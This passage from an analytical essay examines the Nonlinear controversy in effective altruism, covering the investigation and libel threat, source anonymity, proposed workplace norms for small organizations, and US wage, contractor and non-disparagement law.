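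Kaufman's example resembles the dispute over Woods's request for medicine. In his example, a source says the accused asked her to carry illegal drugs across a border, and the accused replies that they were over-the-counter medicines and that he thought this was legal. The author can keep, clarify or drop the claim, but can't go back to the source to ask who is right. Kaufman had not tried the method, and he saw that it would fail if the accused didn't believe the author's promise or retaliated out of spite.

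A commenter named Jason pointed out that an author who knowingly publishes a claim its source has retracted could face a significantly higher risk of liability for defamation. This is hard to fix, because the method protects sources by having the author ignore retractions. A source might retract a claim under pressure, but might also do so because it is false. The author could promise to print any retraction next to the claim, but then the accused would again have a reason to seek one.

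Kaufman thought the inquiry was worth doing but the rushed checking was unfair to Nonlinear. TracingWoodgrains went further and called on the community to "declare a mistrial," with a retraction and a public apology. Kaufman thought starting over would do harm. A court can retry a case before jurors who know nothing about it, but by December 2023 everyone interested had read at least one side's case. A new inquiry would also have put Alice and Chloe through the process again.

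### Was the libel threat legitimate?

Habryka read Emerson Spartz's email as intimidation. Spartz had threatened Pace personally with "the maximum damages permitted by law" and called the legal case unambiguous, a description Habryka thought was inaccurate. Habryka believed Lightcone, with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, could pay for a legal defense but Pace's sources could not. One reader wrote that the threat reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98 percent.

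TracingWoodgrains, a law student at the time, considers a lawsuit a proportionate answer to a post that can destroy an organization's reputation. He pointed out that American authors can be liable for a false claim even if they attribute it to a source or say they are unsure of it. But public figures rarely win such cases, because they must show that the author knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. One commenter on *Effective Aspersions* thought honest libel suits were vanishingly rare, and another answered with a list that included suits against Fox News and Rudy Giuliani.

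The email seems to have been both a defense and an attempt at pressure. Spartz had a legitimate interest in stopping false statements. Kaufman, who says many people around him think defamation law is too strong, argued that they shouldn't disapprove of its use as they usually would when an author has published falsehoods without giving the accused a chance to correct them. But the phrase "as is" could have meant that a week's delay would satisfy Spartz or that Pace also had to change the text. Habryka assumed the second. A request to fix a few named claims, with evidence attached, would have been much harder to refuse. The threat gave Lightcone an argument for publishing quickly.

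### Naming the founders but not the sources

One commenter asked why Pace hadn't given everyone a pseudonym, including Nonlinear. Pace wanted to warn people who might work at Nonlinear, which required naming it, but readers didn't need the sources' names. The founders already knew who Alice and Chloe were, so the pseudonyms didn't stop them from replying. Pace doesn't think that former employees who criticize an organization are generally entitled to anonymity, but he made an exception because he believed the founders had signaled that they would retaliate.

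Keeping the sources anonymous seems justified, but it put the founders at a disadvantage. Only the founders' public reputations were at stake, and people who knew Alice or Chloe from elsewhere couldn't easily add what they knew. An author who grants anonymity on these terms has more reason to check the sources' claims.

### How sure should an author be?

Pace has said he would rather publish a terrible accusation, stating that he gives it a 25 percent chance of being true, than wait until he is 90 percent sure. If his estimates are accurate, three out of four accusations published at 25 percent will be false. TracingWoodgrains thinks an author isn't ready to publish while new evidence against the story is arriving or seems likely to arrive. Applied strictly, this rule would let the accused block a story by promising more evidence, so it works only with a deadline like Greenberg's.

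How much an author should check also depends on what the author claims. In the paragraph he drafted in March 2023, Pace wrote only that he had heard anonymous reports, couldn't vouch for them, and thought something seriously bad had more likely than not happened. One commenter on Miller's note said they would have published something similarly limited after 10 to 15 hours of work. But in September, Pace predicted that Nonlinear would more likely than not "chew up and spit out" other young EAs if it kept hiring. Habryka said the goal was to publish evidence already in circulation so that people could refute it, not to judge. TracingWoodgrains noted that this goal is hard to reconcile with Pace's prediction.

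In December 2023 Habryka called *Effective Aspersions* premature and asked readers to wait a week or two for Pace's response. He acknowledged that it seemed somewhat contradictory for Lightcone to ask for time, and offered to discuss this once the response was out. Pace, who had limited his recheck partly to preserve his own sanity, has published no known response. In a 2025 review of *Effective Aspersions*, his own essay, TracingWoodgrains stood by it in full and wrote that nothing he had since learned, in public or in private, had meaningfully changed his assessment. Another reviewer was still confused about Nonlinear, but had come to believe that stories should be accurate and that it isn't enough for them to be informative and carry caveats.

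## What rules should small organizations follow?

Nonlinear's founders have said they won't repeat the arrangement they had with Alice and Chloe. Their critics want other small organizations to avoid it too, but disagree about which part caused the trouble.

### Norms, consent and structure

One of the most upvoted comments under Pace's post argued that few of these disputes would have arisen in an ordinary workplace. The commenter agreed that many professional norms are stupid, but thought people can usually tell which ones by asking whether there is a good reason for them. Nobody needs to wear high heels to work in an office, for example, but bosses have a good reason not to live with their staff, because housemates get along better when neither has much power over the other.

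Someone replied that many people would fail this test in practice. A persuasive employer can always explain why a norm doesn't apply, and a new employee who wants a friendly workplace may believe it. It is safer to ask someone who does the same job elsewhere and has no connection to the boss. Another commenter, who had been seriously hurt in a similarly informal project, wanted leaders to have to justify skipping a rule, rather than junior staff having to justify following it. This commenter guessed that a few such guidelines, including not living with employees, would have prevented more than 90 percent of Alice's and Chloe's problems. That estimate seems too high, because Woods could have sent her later texts to Alice from any kind of workplace.

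Someone at Lightcone strongly downvoted the comment about professional norms. Lightcone's main complaint was that Nonlinear's founders threatened retaliation and tried to control what people said about them. This behavior may be more common in conventional companies than in EA.

The founders' defense depends mostly on consent. Nonlinear says that Chloe beat 75 other applicants, that many people would have loved the job, and that most people who disliked it would have quit. Pace also thinks adults may accept jobs that end up hurting them, but he believed the founders had intimidated Alice and Chloe into some of what they accepted. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on Brennan's review, distinguished workers by experience. He thinks some people are sophisticated enough that paying them mostly in kind, where it is illegal, is more like jaywalking than shoplifting, but he didn't put Alice and Chloe in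 that group.

Chloe knew about the stipend before she started, so her consent is a good answer to complaints about it. It is a weaker answer to complaints about things she learned after flying out, such as how much driving the job involved. Quitting is also harder when the employer provides housing.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, complained that many effective altruists praise bold experiments but harshly punish visible failures. Another commenter asked for examples and offered a counterexample, saying that people had held up the charity Evidence Action as a model of taking responsibility after it ended its program No Lean Season because the program didn't work. The comparison with Nonlinear is imperfect, because when a charity program fails, donors lose money and the people it was meant to help lose a benefit, whereas much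 of the harm from a failed experiment in living with your staff falls on the most junior person.

A commenter named Holly blamed what she called bad engineering. She thought the community encourages people to try loosely defined arrangements, then treats each failure as proof of someone's bad character. She also thought people assume they don't need boundaries if they are good or smart enough. Another commenter wanted workers to share power, as they do in cooperatives.

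Bensinger liked Holly's approach for most cases but not for this one. He was most concerned about the threats and the attempts to shut down criticism, which he considered a matter of integrity. Holly answered that it didn't seem obviously unethical for Nonlinear to protect its reputation, and that she read Woods's text about ending Alice's career as a response to a threat from Alice. Bensinger replied with a hypothetical in which Alice had been falsely telling people that malaria nets don't work, and Woods had threatened to release damaging facts about Alice unless she stopped. He thought the message would still be terrible even though Woods would be defending the truth with nothing to gain, because a community where people settled disagreements this way would be far more toxic. Holly granted that he had good points, but was still nervous about punishing people heavily for what might be a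 mistake.

Another reader noticed that Bensinger was mostly explaining where the harm came from and Holly was asking what to change, so they could both be right. Better structure can make some threats less effective, though it can't make a boss honest. Woods's offer of help with housing put pressure on Alice because she needed somewhere to live. But Woods's warning about Alice's career would have been just as frightening to someone with savings and a lease.

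### The proposals

Pace's advice on contracts and pay was for anyone working with Woods or either Spartz brother, but he also stated two principles for any professional field. Brennan proposed norms for the whole EA movement. Nonlinear described only the changes it had made itself.

| Proposal | Whose | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal employment contracts, with every financial agreement in messages the worker keeps | Pace | Disputes about what the two sides agreed |
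| Pay mainly as a salary wired to the worker's bank account, and no unpaid work | Pace | Depending on the boss for everyday spending |
| Former staff can talk openly about the job and keep working in the field | Pace | Fear of retaliation |
| Pay in money, not trips | Brennan | Benefits that the worker can't save or exchange |
| Nobody is at once your employee, friend, housemate, mentee and cleaner | Brennan | Not knowing when you are off duty or free to refuse |
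| Standard accounting and all required filings | Brennan | Nobody knowing what a worker actually received |
| No asking staff to commit felonies unrelated to their job | Brennan | Staff carrying legal risk for the boss |
| All staff remote, a different pay structure, experienced assistants | Nonlinear | Shared housing, disputed pay and poor fit |

Nonlinear's changes cover much of what its critics asked for, since remote workers choose their own homes and friends. But Nonlinear lists no change in how it treats former staff who criticize it. Hiring experienced assistants should prevent some disappointment over chores, although it also excludes beginners.

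Pace's principle about staying in the field has an exception for people who did something egregiously wrong. The founders believe Alice did, so the principle doesn't settle whether Woods was entitled to give her bad references. His principle about speaking openly has no such exception, and he said that by default he wouldn't work with someone who broke it.

In *An Incomplete List of Things I Think EAs Probably Shouldn’t Do*, a forum user called Rocky warns against living with coworkers, especially people who report to you, and against keeping someone as a full-time contractor for the long term. Rocky also says that employers should offer housing only for a short, fixed period, because otherwise workers lose their homes when they lose their jobs.

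One commenter warned that organizations add a safeguard after every visible failure and never consider the downsides. Banning shared housing could cost EAs thousands of dollars a month in extra rent and leave some of them lonelier. Another commenter gave examples of such arrangements going well over about 15 years of work, including au pairs and a seasonal job in a rural area. Rocky answered that many items on the list are fine nine times out of ten, but the tenth case may be bad enough to outweigh the rest.

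The reply about safeguards also suggested a compromise: letting anyone in free employer housing stay for about three months after they quit or lose the job. At the rate Nonlinear spent on Chloe's rent, that would cost about $5,800 per departure. This seems like a good rule for a small team that needs to live together, because it removes much of the pressure not to quit. But few people would enjoy living with their former boss for three more months, so paying them the same amount in cash would probably be better.

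### What US law already requires

Several of these proposals restate the law. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main US wage law, guarantees a minimum wage to employees but not to independent contractors. An employer misclassifies a worker if it treats them as a contractor when the law would count them as an employee.

The federal test is about to change. On November 19, 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule that takes effect on January 22, 2027. It asks whether a worker is really in business for themselves or depends economically on the employer. Two core factors help decide this:

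- how much control the employer has over the work
- whether the worker can make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment.

The worker's skill, the permanence of the relationship and how closely the work fits into the employer's operations can also count. Actual practice matters more than what the contract allows.

The new rule replaces a U.S. Department of Labor rule that took effect in March 2024 and weighed all the circumstances together without singling out core factors. The 2024 rule formally remains in place until January. However, the department told its enforcement staff in May 2025 to stop applying it, according to *Department of Labor proposes new rule*, a timeline from the Economic Policy Institute think tank.

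The federal rule doesn't change tax law or override state law. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *DOL proposes independent contractor rule to replace Biden-era standard* (2026) that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have stricter tests. California's test matters for AI safety because many of the field's organizations are in or near San Francisco. Known as the ABC test, it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the employer proves that the worker is free from the employer's control, does work outside the employer's usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work. A full-time researcher at a research group would usually fail the second condition.

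Chloe looks like an employee under either federal approach. The founders assigned her tasks, and she had no business of her own in which to make a profit or loss. Alice's case is harder. According to Pace, Woods thought of her as an employee from the end of February 2022, while Emerson Spartz considered her a friend and collaborator and her stipend a gift. She later managed a project budget, but managing someone else's money didn't make her a contractor.

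### Did $1,000 a month meet the minimum wage?

Kaufman thought Nonlinear had misclassified the two workers if it paid them as contractors while they were in practice employees. He added that $1,000 a month is well below the minimum wage in Puerto Rico, where the group spent part of its time. He thought the two might be owed back pay and could consider seeing an employment lawyer soon.

Puerto Rico's minimum wage in 2022 was $8.50 an hour, above the federal minimum of $7.25. A 40-hour week averages 173.3 hours a month (40 × 52 ÷ 12), so full-time pay at the minimum comes to:

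$8.50 × 173.3 = $1,473 a month

The cash stipend falls $473 short of that, or about 32 percent. On its own, it would have covered about 27 hours of work a week.

Housing could bring Chloe's pay up to the minimum wage. Federal law lets employers count the reasonable cost of meals and lodging toward it, and Nonlinear was spending roughly $1,940 a month on her rent. A quarter of that would close the gap. But the employer has to keep records of the cost, the worker has to accept the lodging voluntarily, and the lodging has to be mainly for the worker's benefit. All three conditions are open to dispute. The founders seem to have added up the costs only afterwards, Alice and Chloe say the founders refused to pay for a separate place, and the founders benefited from having an assistant in the house. Flights and equipment for work wouldn't count.

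To exempt administrative staff in Puerto Rico from the federal minimum wage, an employer had to pay them at least $455 a week, not counting room and board. Chloe's stipend was about $231 a week, so calling her a manager wouldn't have exempted her.

A lawyer would still need several facts that the two sides haven't established in public:

- Who the legal employer was. It could have been the charity, its fiscal sponsor, Emerson Spartz personally, or more than one of them.
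- How many hours each person worked, and where. The federal minimum doesn't apply to weeks worked entirely in a foreign country.
- Whether federal wage law covered the work. It doesn't automatically cover everyone at a small charity, though it does cover people who regularly handle business across state lines.
- What Puerto Rico's own law says about contractors and about pay in kind.

Kaufman was right that the workers would have to act quickly. Federal law allows two years to bring a wage claim, or three if the violation was willful, so any federal claim from the first half of 2022 has almost certainly expired.

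Teams that travel also have to follow immigration law. People who enter the US as visitors generally can't take an ordinary job there. The H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, requires a job that normally needs a degree and pays at least the local going rate. It covers only that specialist job, so the employer can't add household chores. The work can't start before the visa is approved. Because the process is slow and uncertain, a team of five may do better to let the person work legally from their home country.

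### Protections a small team can use

A fiscal sponsor can solve many of these problems. In the fullest kind of sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, runs payroll and holds the money. In a lighter kind, the sponsor only receives grants and passes them on, so the project still has to hire its own staff. Sponsors often charge 5 to 15 percent of income. A team of five with a $600,000 budget would pay $30,000 to $90,000 a year, which is a lot, but less than hiring someone full time to do the same work.

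Nonlinear's sponsor didn't help Alice or Chloe because their pay didn't go through it. Brennan argues that they could have been employed by either Rethink Charity or Spartz Philanthropies, which still existed after it lost its tax exemption. Whether Rethink Charity could have employed them depends on what its agreement with Nonlinear allowed. Before Brennan's review, Woods had defended the arrangement in Nonlinear's response to Pace, writing that startups normally begin work before they incorporate. She said that setting up the organization was one of the first tasks she gave Chloe, who didn't finish it in her five months. But this made Chloe responsible for creating her own legal employer, when she had less power than anyone else who could have done it.

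A sponsor can also make it clear who owns a project. Clara Collier told Brennan that *Asterisk* was separating from its sponsor and that the money she had raised would go with her. Alice and the founders had no shared understanding of who owned the Productivity Fund.

A team that doesn't want a sponsor can run its own payroll. In the US, the employer pays 7.65 percent of salary in Social Security and Medicare taxes, or $3,825 on a $50,000 salary, and a fairly small fee for a payroll service. Payroll would have given Chloe pay she could spend as she liked and a record of it, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from asking her to work on her day off.

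Funders can insist on some of this before they pay, as the EA Infrastructure Fund did with the recruiting agency that Nonlinear was incubating. Asking for employment contracts and payroll records would require little of a grantee beyond paperwork, but it would have less effect on a group that can run on a founder's money. It isn't clear how many AI safety funders set such conditions now. Brennan also proposes keeping Nonlinear from promoting itself at EA conferences and on the job board of the career advice group 80,000 Hours until its founders accept the four norms.

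Staff can take complaints to the Community Health team for free. As Chana described it in 2023, the team may decline to act if the complainant won't let it ask for the other side, and it doesn't promise amnesty to people who reveal their own misconduct. According to a commenter, it handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm in a 12-month period around 2021. The team has much less influence over an AI safety group that doesn't depend on EA funders or events. It had heard many of the complaints about Nonlinear a year before Pace published.

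US charities can generally use volunteers and interns who freely agree to work without pay, but employees can't volunteer extra hours doing their regular job. Pace reports that some of Nonlinear's remote interns regretted working for free and raised this with Woods, who sounded positive but never got back to them. Paying an intern $20 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months costs about $5,200. A team that can't afford this could at least put the terms in writing and keep the internship short.

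Non-disparagement agreements are promises not to speak badly of the other party, often in return for money or help. US labor law protects most employees who discuss their pay and working conditions, and in 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that even offering a severance agreement that broadly bans criticism can be illegal. The board's position tends to shift with its membership. California requires many such agreements to say that workers may still discuss conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The state's 2025 law protecting AI whistleblowers applies to companies that train the most powerful models, so it doesn't cover the staff of a small charity.

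The board's protections also exclude contractors and supervisors, so a misclassified worker might first have to prove that they were an employee. And rules about formal agreements don't easily apply to a text message like the one Woods sent Alice. A small organization can go further at no cost by promising in every contract that it won't punish former staff for truthful statements about their pay and treatment. Such a promise would have ruled out Woods's condition that Alice not say "bad things." It would not have settled the founders' main complaint, that Alice's statements were false.
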